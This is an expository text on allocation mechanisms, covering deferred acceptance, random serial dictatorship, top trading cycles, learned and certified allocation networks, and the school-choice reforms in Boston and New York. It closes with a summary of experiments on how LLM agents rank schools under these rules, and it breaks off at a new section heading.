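# Proved Allocation Mechanisms and Learned Allocation Policies

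## Allocation rules, what can be proved about them, and how one is learned

An allocation problem arises when people want more of something than there is, and somebody has to decide who gets it. Examples include school places, training posts for new doctors, donor kidneys and places for refugees to settle. Law or custom rules out prices in most of these cases, so the authority in charge needs some other rule. Much of the theory of such rules starts from Gale and Shapley's *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted in 2013). The body that places American medical graduates in hospitals had been using much the same procedure as the one in the paper since the early 1950s.

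A mechanism is a fixed rule, written by a designer, that turns participants' reports into an allocation, and anybody can try to prove things about it. A learned allocation policy is a rule, or a decisive part of one, whose parameters a computer fits to data or simulations. Fitting can serve goals for which nobody has a good formula, but the resulting policy usually comes with weaker proofs or none. The choice between the two matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves want. An aligned system must do this even under pressure, for example when somebody can gain by feeding it false information.

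### Reports, and what to ask of a rule

The market consists of workers and firms, and each firm has one post. Every worker $w$ ranks the firms, and $f \succ_w f'$ means that $w$ prefers firm $f$ to firm $f'$. The ranking also includes $\bot$, which stands for staying unmatched, and any firm below $\bot$ is unacceptable to $w$. Firms rank workers in the same way. A report is the ranking a participant submits, which may not be the true one. The mechanism $g$ takes the full set of reports, called a profile and written $\succ$, and returns a matching $\mu = g(\succ)$, in which $\mu(w)$ is the firm that $w$ gets and $\mu(f)$ is the worker that $f$ gets. The same model applies to schools, except that each school has more than one place and its "ranking" is often a priority order that the authorities set.

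A mechanism is strategyproof if no participant can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write $\succ_{-i}$ for everybody's reports except participant $i$'s, and $g_i$ for what $i$ receives. Then for every $i$, every true ranking $\succ_i$, every false one $\succ'_i$ and every $\succ_{-i}$,

$$g_i(\succ_i, \succ_{-i}) \;\succeq_i\; g_i(\succ'_i, \succ_{-i}).$$

Because the condition covers every $\succ_{-i}$, a participant doesn't need to guess what the others will report. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) argue in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* that the condition makes a mechanism fairer, because working out the best lie takes effort and know-how, and some people have much more of both than others.

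If a mechanism assigns lotteries, we need to define when one lottery is better than another. *Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching* (Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses a strict definition, under which telling the truth must give a worker at least as high a chance of getting their first choice as any lie would, at least as high a chance of getting one of their top two, and so on down the list of acceptable firms. A participant's regret is the most they could gain by misreporting, with the others' reports fixed. A mechanism is strategyproof if every participant has zero regret at every profile.

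A matching $\mu$ is stable if nobody gets a partner they find unacceptable and no worker and firm would both rather have each other than what they got; in symbols, there is no pair $(w, f)$ with $f \succ_w \mu(w)$ and $w \succ_f \mu(f)$. Such a pair, called a blocking pair, has good reason to ignore the announced matching and make a private deal, so an unstable matching has to be enforced. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, gives the example of American high-school athletes, who sign letters of intent that stop them from negotiating with any other college.

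A matching $\mu$ is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Formally, no other feasible matching $\nu$ has $\nu(i) \succeq_i \mu(i)$ for every $i$ and $\nu(i) \succ_i \mu(i)$ for at least one. If $i$ ranges over both pupils and schools, every stable matching is efficient. But school authorities usually consider only the pupils' welfare and treat the schools' priorities as constraints, and then a stable matching can be inefficient.

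### Deferred acceptance

The procedure of Gale and Shapley, deferred acceptance or DA, runs as follows when workers propose.

1. Every worker proposes to the firm at the top of his or her list.
2. Every firm compares its new proposals with the one it already holds, if any. It keeps the best acceptable one on hold and rejects the rest.
3. Every rejected worker proposes to the next acceptable firm on the list.
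4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no worker has a proposal left to make. Only then do the held proposals become final.

A firm with several posts holds that many proposals at once. The procedure stops because nobody proposes to the same firm twice. With $n$ workers and $n$ firms, all acceptable to each other, it takes at most $n^2 - 2n + 2$ rounds. The result is stable. To see why, suppose worker $w$ prefers firm $f$ to their final match. Then $w$ proposed to $f$ earlier, and $f$ rejected $w$ for somebody it preferred. A firm only replaces a worker with one it prefers, so $f$ still prefers the worker it ended with to $w$, and the pair does not block.

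Ravindranath and colleagues give a small market that is good for working by hand. Everyone finds everyone acceptable.

| | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 3rd choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ | $f_1$ |
| $w_2$ | $f_2$ | $f_1$ | $f_3$ |
| $w_3$ | $f_1$ | $f_3$ | $f_2$ |
| $f_1$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
| $f_2$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_1$ |
| $f_3$ | $w_3$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |

In round one, $w_1$ and $w_2$ both propose to $f_2$, and $w_3$ proposes to $f_1$. Firm $f_2$ holds $w_2$ and rejects $w_1$, while $f_1$ holds $w_3$, its only proposal. In round two, $w_1$ proposes to $f_3$, which has nobody and accepts. The final matching is $w_1$–$f_3$, $w_2$–$f_2$, $w_3$–$f_1$. Two workers get their first choice and the third gets its second, but firm $f_1$ gets its last choice.

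Now suppose $f_1$ falsely declares $w_3$ unacceptable. The proposals in round one are the same, but $f_1$ rejects $w_3$ and is left unmatched. In round two $w_1$ and $w_3$ both propose to $f_3$, which prefers $w_3$ and rejects $w_1$. In round three $w_1$ proposes to $f_1$, its only remaining option, and $f_1$ accepts. The matching is now $w_1$–$f_1$, $w_2$–$f_2$, $w_3$–$f_3$. By rejecting a worker it was willing to employ, $f_1$ set off a chain of rejections that led its favourite worker to propose to it.

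If the firms had proposed, they would have reached this second matching in one round while reporting their true preferences, because each firm's first choice is a different worker. Both matchings are stable. Gale and Shapley proved that every proposer does at least as well under DA as under any other stable matching. The designer therefore has to decide which side proposes, and that decision can heavily favour one side.

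### Why no stable rule keeps both sides honest

Worker-proposing DA is strategyproof for the workers. Dubins and Freedman (1981), in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, and Roth (1982) each proved that a proposer can never get a better match by submitting a false ranking while everyone else's reports stay fixed. The lie by $f_1$ shows that this guarantee does not extend to the side receiving proposals. Roth also proved that no stable procedure is strategyproof for both sides.

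The three-by-three market shows why. Worker $w_2$ and firm $f_2$ are each other's first choice, so every stable matching pairs them. That leaves two stable matchings, one found by worker-proposing DA and the other by firm-proposing DA, and any stable mechanism must choose between them when everybody reports truthfully. If it chooses the workers' matching, $f_1$ can strike $w_3$ off its list. Only the firms' matching is then stable, so the mechanism has to give $f_1$ its first choice. If it chooses the firms' matching, $w_1$ can strike off $f_1$, which leaves only the workers' matching stable and gives $w_1$ its second choice instead of its third. Tossing a coin between the two matchings does not help, because $f_1$ would still rather have $w_1$ for certain. Roth's proof uses a different market of the same size, also with exactly two stable matchings. The argument does not depend on how the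 mechanism works inside, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a written procedure.

Roth also showed that under DA the receiving side never gains by lying about its first choice, only about lower ones. He thought the remaining incentive to lie was tolerable when the receivers are institutions, because colleges that rank applicants by grades or exam scores and are subject to anti-discrimination law have less room to lie undetected.

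Dubins and Freedman proved that a coalition of lying proposers cannot all do strictly better. They had hoped for the stronger result that if one liar gains, another must lose, but Gale sent them a counterexample. Students $A$, $B$ and $C$ apply to universities $U$, $V$ and $W$. $A$ ranks them $U, V, W$; $B$ ranks them $V, U, W$; $C$ ranks them $V, W, U$. University $U$ ranks the students $B, A, C$ and $V$ ranks them $A, C, B$. Honest DA gives $A$–$V$, $B$–$U$, $C$–$W$. If $C$ ranks $W$ first instead, $C$ still gets $W$, but $A$ gets $U$ and $B$ gets $V$, which are their first choices. So $C$ can help $B$ without doing worse. The honest outcome is also wasteful, because $A$ and $B$ would both prefer to swap and $C$ would be unaffected. DA rules out the swap because $V$ and $C$ would then form a blocking pair.

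### Random serial dictatorship

The other standard mechanism gives up stability and gets efficiency in exchange. Under random serial dictatorship, RSD, a lottery puts the participants in random order, each order being equally likely. The first takes the best option on his or her list, the second takes the best of what remains, and so on until the options or the people run out. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, write it as an average over the $n!$ possible orders $\sigma$ of $n$ participants, where $\mathrm{SD}_\sigma$ is the result of choosing in the order $\sigma$:

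$$\mathrm{RSD}(\succ) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma} \mathrm{SD}_\sigma(\succ).$$

RSD is strategyproof because a person's report doesn't affect their place in the queue or what earlier people take, and reporting truthfully gets them the best item left when their turn comes. Each possible outcome is also Pareto efficient, since anyone who wanted something better would have to take it from somebody earlier in the order.

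In the example, suppose that the workers take turns choosing and the firms have no say. Workers $w_1$ and $w_2$ both want $f_2$ most, so whichever of them chooses first gets it. In three of the six orders, $w_1$ gets $f_2$'s post, even though $f_2$ ranks $w_1$ last and $w_2$ and $f_2$ rank each other first. Ravindranath and colleagues use a variant in which firms take turns too, which matches $w_2$ with $f_2$ with probability 3/4. That variant has a further defect, in that a worker or firm whose turn comes early can claim a partner who finds them unacceptable.

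Ben Zaquen and Holzman determined when RSD is the only mechanism that produces efficient outcomes, is strategyproof, and gives identical lotteries to people with identical rankings. They considered markets in which people rank objects and prefer any object to nothing. RSD is the only such mechanism when there are at most three people, or exactly four people and four objects. In every other market, other mechanisms also have these properties. In markets of any realistic size, there could therefore be another rule that has the same properties and does better on some other measure, and a computer search might find it.

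### How a computer learns a rule

A learned policy begins as a formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which researchers write together as $\theta$. In the network that Ravindranath and colleagues built for markets of four workers and four firms, there are a little over 200,000 of them. The network takes in the eight rankings, coded as 32 numbers, and puts out a table with the probability of each worker–firm match. With random parameters the table is useless. Training improves it, and for that the designers need a sample of cases and a loss function, a formula that scores how badly the policy did on them. Theirs was

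$$\lambda \cdot \mathrm{stv}(g^\theta) + (1-\lambda)\cdot \mathrm{rgt}(g^\theta),$$

where $\mathrm{stv}$ measures how far the matches fall short of stability, $\mathrm{rgt}$ is average regret, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the first matters against the second. Roth's theorem is the reason the formula needs a $\lambda$ at all, since no setting of $\theta$ can bring both terms to zero on every profile. The computer works out the loss on a batch of simulated profiles, nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers it, and starts again with a fresh batch. Here it did so 50,000 times, with 1,024 profiles in each batch. Afterwards the researchers scored the finished network on a test set, 204,800 profiles in this case, to learn how it does on cases that did not shape it.

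A network like this maps reported preferences directly to an allocation. It takes the same inputs as a mechanism, so we can ask the same questions about it as about deferred acceptance (DA), including whether participants can gain by misreporting their preferences.

Other learned policies predict first and optimise afterwards. An agency that places refugees might use the records of earlier arrivals to estimate the chance $\hat y_{ij}$ that person $i$ finds work in town $j$, and then choose the placement $\mu$ that makes $\sum_i \hat y_{i\mu(i)}$ as large as the towns' capacities allow. Only $\hat y$ is learned, and the second step is ordinary optimisation. The loss function measures the gap between predicted and recorded outcomes, but the records are incomplete because nobody knows how a person would have fared in towns where they never lived. If people submit no rankings, they have none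 to falsify, so strategyproofness holds trivially and offers little reassurance. The main concerns are then whether the predictions are right and whether the predicted outcome is what people want.

### Four strengths of assurance

The statements above about DA and RSD are theorems. They hold for any number of workers and any profile, including profiles nobody has ever submitted, because the proofs use only the definition of each rule.

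A learned policy can also have a proved guarantee, called a guarantee by construction, if its structure rules out violations at every setting of the parameters. *MenuNet* (Sun and Yokoo, 2026) guarantees that students do best by ranking schools honestly. Its network computes a menu for each student, which lists the chance that each school will be open to that student, using everybody's reports except the student's own. The student then tries the schools in the order of his or her list and takes the first one that is open. Suppose the menu gives your favourite school a 0.5 chance of being open and your second choice a 0.8 chance. An honest list gets you the favourite with probability 0.5 and the second choice with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Reversing the list gets you the second choice with probability 0.8 and the favourite with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Your chance of a place is 0.9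 either way, but the honest list gives you a better chance at your favourite. Because students can't change their own menus by lying, the guarantee holds even for an untrained network. It doesn't cover schools that misstate their priorities. MenuNet is trained to reduce envy among students and wasted places, but its performance on these goals has only been measured, not proved.

When a model's structure does not rule out violations of a property, one can still try to certify the trained model by proving that it never violates the property by more than a stated amount. Curry and colleagues took a step towards this for auctions, where participants report how much they value each item and the network sets both winners and payments. They built the network from piecewise-linear components so that an optimisation solver could represent it exactly and find the most profitable lie for one bidder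 at one profile of valuations. Each result holds only for the profile tested, and they repeated the calculation for 1,000 profiles.

In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) certify the whole rule at once for single-item auctions. A rule that names one winner is strategyproof, given the right payments, if and only if a winner who raises their bid always remains the winner. Their solver searches for bids that violate this condition. If it finds none, the network is fully strategyproof. If it finds a violation, they train the network further against that counterexample, and as a last resort a repair step raises the price the winner faces until no violation is left. The method works only for tiny networks, because the search soon becomes too large. Any later change to the parameters requires a new proof.

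A low average violation on test data is the weakest of the four, and the auctions of Curry and colleagues show how it misleads. Researchers usually measure regret by searching for profitable lies in small steps, and the search can miss the best ones. In these auctions, measured regret was only about 60 to 80 per cent of the true regret found by the solver. The average also hid differences between profiles. Most had very little regret, but a few had about 0.1, in an auction where a bidder could gain at most 2. Ravindranath and colleagues avoided the faulty search because, with four firms to rank, they could try every possible lie, but they could not try every profile. Even if every worker must rank all the firms and every firm all the workers, four workers and four firms can produce 24⁸ profiles, about 110 billion, and the test set held 204,800. A sample of that size estimates the average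 very accurately but reveals little about the worst case. Even the average may not hold under distribution shift, when the preferences in use differ from the simulated ones used in training.

Each of these assurances covers only a stated property and assumes a particular model of the participants. The theorem that workers cannot gain by lying under DA assumes that each has a fixed, strict ranking, cares only about his or her own match, and acts alone. Student $C$ above violated the last condition, but that example does not contradict the theorem. Roth pointed out that a college that wants a geographically mixed class cannot express this preference directly in his model, because it must rank applicants one by one. At best it can approximate the mix, for example by ranking students from New Mexico above equally qualified ones from New York. The strength of an assurance also does not determine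 how much the property it covers is worth. A modest average on test data might be evidence that refugees will find work, while a proof that nobody gains by lying is not. Gale and Shapley acknowledged that their assumptions had taken them far from real admissions offices. They wrote that by the time they reached the marriage problem they had "entered the world of mathematical make-believe", and they claimed only that some of their ideas might be useful in certain phases of admissions.

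## School places in Boston and New York

Gale and Shapley hoped some of their ideas might be useful in admissions. About forty years later, New York (in 2003) and Boston (in 2005) chose deferred acceptance (DA) to assign children to public schools. Boston already had a central procedure that ran smoothly and gave most families the school they had ranked first. The city dropped it because parents could do better by lying about their preferences, and only some of them knew this.

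### The Boston mechanism

Families in Boston ranked up to five schools, and the district set each school's priorities. Children already at the school or one of its feeder schools came first, followed by children with a sibling there and then, for half of the seats, children who lived within walking distance. A lottery settled the order within each group.

Under the old procedure, which economists call the Boston mechanism, each school first considered only the children who had ranked it first, and gave them seats in priority order until the seats or the children ran out. In the second step, schools with seats left considered the unplaced children who had ranked them second, and so on down the lists. Each seat was final once given, whereas under DA all seats stay provisional until the end.

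In a simple example, three schools, X, Y and Z, have one seat each. Children a and b both rank them X, Y, Z, and child c ranks them Y, Z, X. School X gives b priority over a, and Y gives a priority over c. If all three children rank honestly, the Boston mechanism assigns b to X and c to Y in the first step. Y is then full, so a ends up at Z. Child a loses Y to c, despite having higher priority there, because a ranked X first. By falsely ranking Y first, a would get Y. Under DA, a gets Y with the honest ranking. X rejects a, a proposes to Y, and Y drops c for a.

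Boston's school guide advised parents to consider less popular schools if they wanted a better chance at their "first choice". *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006), by economists who worked with the district, quotes a parents' group that went further, telling members either to put an undersubscribed school they liked at the top, or to gamble on a popular one and put a safe school second. Officials still doubted at first that parents ranked schools strategically. The economists asked them which elementary school was the most popular, and they named the Lyndon. When asked whether every nearby family ranked it first, the officials said of course not, because you cannot get into the Lyndon without priority.

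Strategic behaviour is hard to prove from the lists alone, since the families' true preferences are unknown. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues therefore looked for a choice that is a mistake whatever the family wants. A school is overdemanded if more children rank it first than it has seats. Such a school fills up in step one, so ranking it second wastes a choice. Many parents evidently knew this. The Lyndon had 50 places, and 151 families ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. Parents who applied to citywide schools, which had no neighbourhood group behind them, seem to have known it less well. The Timilty middle school had 263 seats, and 618 families ranked it first, 536 second and 388 third, although nobody who ranked it second or third had any chance of a seat there.

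Of 15,135 children in the 2001–02 data, 2,910 listed overdemanded schools as their top two choices, and 782 of these got no place. At least 63 of the 782 would have got a school on their list if they had left out their second choice. That number is small, but it includes only one kind of error, and only cases where it is clear, without guessing what the family preferred, that correcting the error would have changed the result.

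### Why the two cities changed

Boston's superintendent, Thomas Payzant, told the School Committee in 2005 that a strategyproof algorithm "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. The algorithm also let the district give every family the same correct advice and treat parents' lists as evidence of which schools they wanted. Before the change, the lists were misleading. Many parents had put a school first because they could get it, so the share of children who got their stated first choice, between 77 and 86 per cent, overstated the system's success.

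Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, support the fairness argument with a model of the Boston mechanism in which some families report their preferences honestly and others choose their best response. In equilibrium, children of honest families in effect lose priority to children of strategic ones. Strategic families do at least as well in the best equilibrium as they would under deferred acceptance (DA), so they have a reason to resist the reform.

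Strategyproofness does not guarantee that honest families, individually or as a group, do better under DA than under the Boston mechanism. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, studied large random markets in which priorities sort children into only a few broad classes, and found that many honest children can prefer the Boston mechanism while many others prefer DA. One argument for the Boston mechanism is that a family that risks its first choice on a popular school reveals how much it wants that school, which a plain ranking cannot express.

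New York's old system worked much worse than Boston's. More than 90,000 children a year went through three rounds of offers, acceptances and waiting lists, with too few offers to place everybody. Some schools gave preference to children who ranked them first or second, and some hid seats from the district to fill later with children they preferred. *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, 2009) explains that the city needed a stable rule because schools were hiding seats. Many New York schools rank applicants themselves, so under an unstable rule a school and a child who prefer each other to their assignments can arrange a place outside the official match.

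In its first year under DA, New York had to send about 3,000 children to schools they had not listed, a tenth of the previous year's number, according to *The New York City High School Match* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth). *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak, 2017) uses estimates of families' preferences to calculate that the new system achieved 80 per cent of the largest possible gain over sending every child to a neighbourhood school. Some of the improvement comes from making one coordinated offer per child, and other central rules would probably have produced that part too.

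New York's mechanism differs slightly from the one in the theorems because a family may list at most 12 schools. A family that likes 15 has to choose which to leave out, and that choice can be strategic. The limit does not matter for the 72 to 80 per cent of applicants who list fewer than 12.

### Proofs of the two guarantees

The proof that DA is stable when each firm has one post also works for schools with many seats. A school rejects an acceptable child only when children with higher priority fill all its seats. It later replaces any of them only with a child of still higher priority, so the rejected child and the school cannot form a blocking pair.

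The proof that children cannot gain by lying needs two more facts. One is Gale and Shapley's result that DA gives every child the best school he or she gets in any stable matching. Call a school possible for a child if some stable matching places the child there. Suppose DA rejects some child from a possible school, and consider the first such rejection, in which a school $s$ rejects a child $i$. Let $\nu$ be a stable matching that places $i$ at $s$. When $s$ rejects $i$, it is full of children with higher priority than $i$. They cannot all be at $s$ in $\nu$, because $i$ has one of the seats, so some child $j$ among them is elsewhere in $\nu$. No possible school has rejected $j$ yet, so $j$ must prefer $s$ to his or her place in $\nu$. But then $j$ and $s$ block $\nu$, which contradicts its stability.

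The other fact is that if $\mu$ is stable and every child likes $\nu$ at least as well as $\mu$, then $\mu$ and $\nu$ place exactly the same children. Every child with a place in $\mu$ must have one in $\nu$, or they would be worse off. If $\nu$ placed more children, some school would have more children in $\nu$ than in $\mu$. That school would have an empty seat in $\mu$, and a child it gains in $\nu$ would prefer that seat to what they have in $\mu$. That child and the school would block $\mu$.

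Now suppose that child $i$ could get $s$ by lying, and gets something worse than $s$ with an honest list.

1. Replace the lie with a list that names only $s$. The matching the lie produced is still stable, and DA gives $i$ the best stable option, so $i$ still gets $s$.
2. Take the honest list and cut off everything below $s$. With the full list, $s$ and every school above it rejected $i$, so with the shorter list $i$ gets no place. The resulting matching is stable, and it stays stable if $i$ also deletes the schools above $s$, since this only removes possible objections.
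3. For the list that names only $s$, there are now two stable matchings, DA's with $i$ placed and another with $i$ unplaced. Every child likes DA's at least as well, so both must place the same children, and they don't.

The contradiction means that no such lie exists.

### What honesty costs

As Gale's counterexample showed, DA can leave children with places they would rather swap. In a new example, three children, $p$, $q$ and $r$, apply to schools X, Y and Z, which again have one seat each. Child $p$ ranks the schools Y, X, Z, and $q$ and $r$ both rank them X, Y, Z. There is no basis for giving any child priority at X, so a lottery sets the order there as $p$, $r$, $q$. The priority order is $q$, $p$, $r$ at Y and $r$, $p$, $q$ at Z. DA gives X to $p$, Y to $q$ and Z to $r$, so $p$ and $q$ each get their second choice, which is the other's first choice. If they swapped, $r$ would be no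 worse off, and the only objection would be that $r$ had a better lottery number at X than $q$.

Running DA and then carrying out the swaps can give students a reason to submit false lists. Suppose $p$'s true list is Y, Z, X instead. DA gives Z to $p$, Y to $q$ and X to $r$, and nobody can do better without making somebody else worse off. But if $p$ knows that the authority will carry out swaps, $p$ can claim to prefer X to Z, receive X in the first stage, and swap it for Y.

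Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues proved that this always happens. One mechanism dominates another if every child always does at least as well under it, and some child does better for some set of lists. Their theorem is that no strategyproof mechanism, stable or not, dominates student-proposing DA, however the lottery breaks ties. Suppose a mechanism $\varphi$ dominates DA. Then for some set of lists it gives a child $i$ a school $s$ that $i$ prefers to the DA outcome. Now suppose $i$'s list names only $s$ and the other lists stay the same. DA leaves $i$ with no place, because otherwise $i$ could have got $s$ under DA by submitting this list in place of the original. Since $\varphi$ dominates DA, it places the same children as DA does, by the fact about who gets a place, so it leaves $i$ out too. But if $i$'s true list names only $s$, $i$ can get $s$ from $\varphi$ by submitting the original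 list, so $\varphi$ is not strategyproof.

The theorem doesn't give the number of children affected, so the New York study estimated it. The study ran DA with 250 different lotteries on the lists that eighth-graders submitted for 2006–07, then looked for improvements. On average, about 1,500 children, or 1.9 per cent, could have moved to a school they preferred without harming anyone or violating any priority except a lottery number. The study calls this the cost of strategyproofness. If the city had also allowed swaps that violated real priorities or schools' own rankings, about 4,300 more children, or 5.5 per cent, could have moved to a school they preferred. But these further swaps would have left nearly 35,000 children in at least one blocking pair, mostly with schools that rank applicants themselves and could have acted on it.

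In Boston, the same calculation for elementary schools found that, on average, 6.5 children could gain from the first kind of improvement and less than one more from the second. The reason the cities differ so much is not settled, but proposed explanations include geography, transport and the younger age of the Boston children.

Both counts take the lists as true and assume that families would submit the same lists under the other rule, which the theorem gives us reason to doubt. Che and Tercieux (2018), in *Efficiency and Stability in Large Matching Markets*, show how much the first assumption matters. Using New York data for 2009–10, they found 5,189 children who could do better than under DA if the submitted lists were true, but about 29,000 when they estimated families' underlying preferences instead. Their explanation is that when most families agree on which schools are good, DA makes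 everyone compete for those schools first, and priorities then decide the outcome much more than individual tastes do.

The design of the lottery also affects how many children get their first choice. New York's officials thought it fairer to draw a new number for each child at every school, but the city chose to use a single number per child after comparing the two methods on the first year's lists. In later simulations on the 2006–07 lists, a single number gave about 32,100 children their first choice, against 29,850 with separate numbers, but left slightly more children without a place. Both methods are strategyproof and stable, so these properties gave no reason to prefer either one.

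### Trading priorities, or waiving them

Boston seriously considered another strategyproof rule, top trading cycles (TTC). Each child points to their favourite school, and each school points to the child with the highest priority there. Following the arrows from any child or school always leads eventually to a circle. Every child in a circle gets a seat at the school they point to and leaves with it, and the remaining children and schools point again.

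TTC is efficient for the children. Those who leave in the first round get their favourite school, and those who leave in each later round get their favourite among the schools that still have seats, so no child can do better without taking a seat from someone who left earlier. It is also strategyproof. A school that points to a child keeps pointing to that child until the child leaves, so a child can try for a better school first without losing any chance to trade.

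The economist Onur Kesten devised efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) to repair DA. It runs DA and finds children who held a seat for a while, made the school reject another child, and then lost the seat. EADA deletes that school from their lists, since their claim only hurt another child, and runs DA again. It repeats this until no such cases remain. In the example, $r$ holds X for a while, which makes X reject $q$, and then loses X to $p$. Once EADA deletes X from $r$'s list, $q$ gets X, $p$ gets Y, and $r$ still ends at Z. One version of EADA deletes schools only from the lists of children who have agreed to waive their priority.

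The three rules give these results in the example:

| | if $p$ reports Y, X, Z | if $p$ reports Y, Z, X |
|---|---|---|
| DA | $p$–X, $q$–Y, $r$–Z | $p$–Z, $q$–Y, $r$–X |
| TTC | $p$–Y, $q$–X, $r$–Z | $p$–Y, $q$–X, $r$–Z |
| EADA | $p$–Y, $q$–X, $r$–Z | $p$–Z, $q$–Y, $r$–X |

In the left column both TTC and EADA improve on DA. EADA also matches DA in the right column, so it dominates DA here and $p$ can gain by lying under it. TTC gives $p$ school Y in either case, so $p$ has no reason to lie. This leaves child $r$ worse off in the right column, where $r$ gets X under DA but only Z under TTC.

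When priorities are real, somebody in $r$'s position has a serious grievance. In Che and Tercieux's data, TTC would have left 18,943 New York children wanting a school that had admitted somebody with lower priority. They propose a version of DA that runs in stages. Children apply one at a time, and once any child has made a set number of applications, all the seats held at that point become final and a new stage begins. This mechanism is not exactly strategyproof, stable or efficient, but it comes close to all three in large markets. In their simulations it was considerably more efficient than DA and only slightly less stable.

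A community task force in Boston recommended TTC in 2003. When the School Committee asked the economists how to choose between TTC and DA, the economists asked whether anybody would mind if two families traded priorities so that each child could attend the school they wanted. At first it seemed that nobody would. But Payzant was uneasy about families trading away a priority that they had only because a sibling attended the school, and the city chose DA. The choice depended on whether a priority is something a family owns or only a way of rationing seats, which mathematics could not settle.

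### Do people report honestly?

These proofs show that lying cannot help a family, but families may still lie. Boston's advisers worried that parents would go on following the old advice for years, so they ran DA on the lists families had written for the Boston mechanism. DA gave 73.7 per cent of elementary children their stated first choice, compared with 77.9 per cent under the Boston mechanism, so a slow change in habits would do little harm.

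The clearest field evidence comes from Israel. In *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2020) studied applicants to graduate programmes in psychology, whom a central match assigns by applicant-proposing DA. Some institutions offer the same course of study with and without funding, and applicants often ranked the unfunded place above the funded one. Like the wasted second choice in Boston, this is an error that researchers can see without knowing applicants' preferences. The blog post *incentive compatibility is not enough* (2020) suggests confusion as a possible reason, and notes that researchers have since seen misreporting in other markets. Old habits may also have played a part, because the match began only in 2014 and replaced a process that left much room for strategy.

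Under DA, leaving a school off your list doesn't change your place if that school would have rejected you anyway. But false lists still do harm when officials use them as data. New York has closed schools partly because few families ranked them.

Laboratory experiments give a better measure of how common misreporting is, because the experimenter assigns the preferences. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) collects the results. Under DA, the share of honest reports has ranged from about 30 to 70 per cent. Under TTC, one experiment found 87 to 96 per cent and another 56 to 72. The result that fits the theory least well comes from an experiment by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, in which 45 to 55 per cent of participants reported honestly under DA and 65 to 70 per cent under EADA, even though EADA, unlike DA, can reward lying. EADA has a weaker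 protection: a participant who sees only their own result, and doesn't know the others' preferences, can never be sure that a lie would have served them better. Perhaps that is closer to what people care about than a guarantee covering every possible set of reports.

One reason for the misreporting may be that DA's guarantee is hard to see. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, cite experiments, surveys and two field studies, one by Hassidim and colleagues and one by Shorrer and Sóvágó, as evidence that many applicants misreport under DA. They ask whether a better way of running DA could help. They use a stricter standard from the economist Shengwu Li, under which a mechanism is obviously strategyproof if, whenever a participant has to act, the worst result they could get by being honest is at least as good as the best they could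 get by lying. Participants can check this without working through what the others might do.

Choosing in turn passes the test because, when your turn comes, you can see what is left and take your favourite. The same rule fails if everybody has to submit a full list in advance, even though the allocation is identical. An honest list might get you your fourth choice if the people ahead of you want your top three, and a false one might get you your second choice if they don't. To see that the false list is no better, you have to recognise that the two outcomes belong to different situations, and people are bad at this.

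Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved that for general priorities no stable mechanism is obviously strategyproof, however the designer arranges the questions. The proof starts from a market with three people on each side and extends to any larger market that contains the same pattern of priorities, as large random markets almost certainly do. A stable mechanism can be obviously strategyproof if the priorities contain no cycle. A cycle occurs when one school ranks three children $a$, $b$, $c$ in that order and another school puts $c$ above $a$. If all schools ranked children by the same exam, for example, there would be no cycle, and children could choose in order of their marks. With sibling and walking-distance priorities, cycles are hard to avoid. A district that wants stability therefore has to ask families to trust a guarantee they can't easily check.

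### When AI agents submit the lists

Families might one day let an AI agent rank schools for them. Hoshino and colleagues tested how such agents behave in small markets with five applicants and five places. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off, both since overtaken by newer models. Each agent received its own preferences, everyone else's preferences and a description of the rule, then submitted a ranking. The instructions for DA and EADA came from the experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, but no prompt told the agents that honesty was the best strategy. The researchers ran every combination of five rules, five sets of preferences and three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries) 100 times with each model. For comparison, they also let the agents negotiate freely.

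In the two markets where lying can help under EADA, the agents reported honestly 95 per cent of the time under DA and 87 per cent under EADA. People in the earlier experiment did so about 55 per cent of the time under DA and 70 per cent under EADA. The agents were more honest than people under both rules and, as the theory predicts, more honest under DA than under EADA. They were honest 99 to 100 per cent of the time under random serial dictatorship (RSD). Under the Boston mechanism they lied often and usually gained by it. If a district kept a manipulable rule because parents were too busy to exploit it, the parents' agents could exploit it instead.

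But the agents did not always behave as the theory predicts. TTC is strategyproof and EADA isn't, yet Gemini's honesty rate under TTC was roughly 70 to 90 per cent, mostly lower than under EADA. GPT showed the opposite pattern. TTC is efficient when the reports are true, but because some were false, fewer than half of its matchings were efficient in some of the job markets. Under EADA, many of the lies made the liar worse off, which looks more like failed reasoning than skilful manipulation. GPT was also less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools, even though the underlying problem was the same.

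Some agents named the mechanisms and their best strategies unprompted. They may have been honest under DA because they had read about it, so the result might not carry over to a new rule that nobody has written about. The experiment also gave every agent a finished preference list. In practice, the agent would first have to learn which schools the family wants, and strategyproofness does not protect the family if the agent gets this wrong.

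## Matching doctors to hospitals when couples apply together

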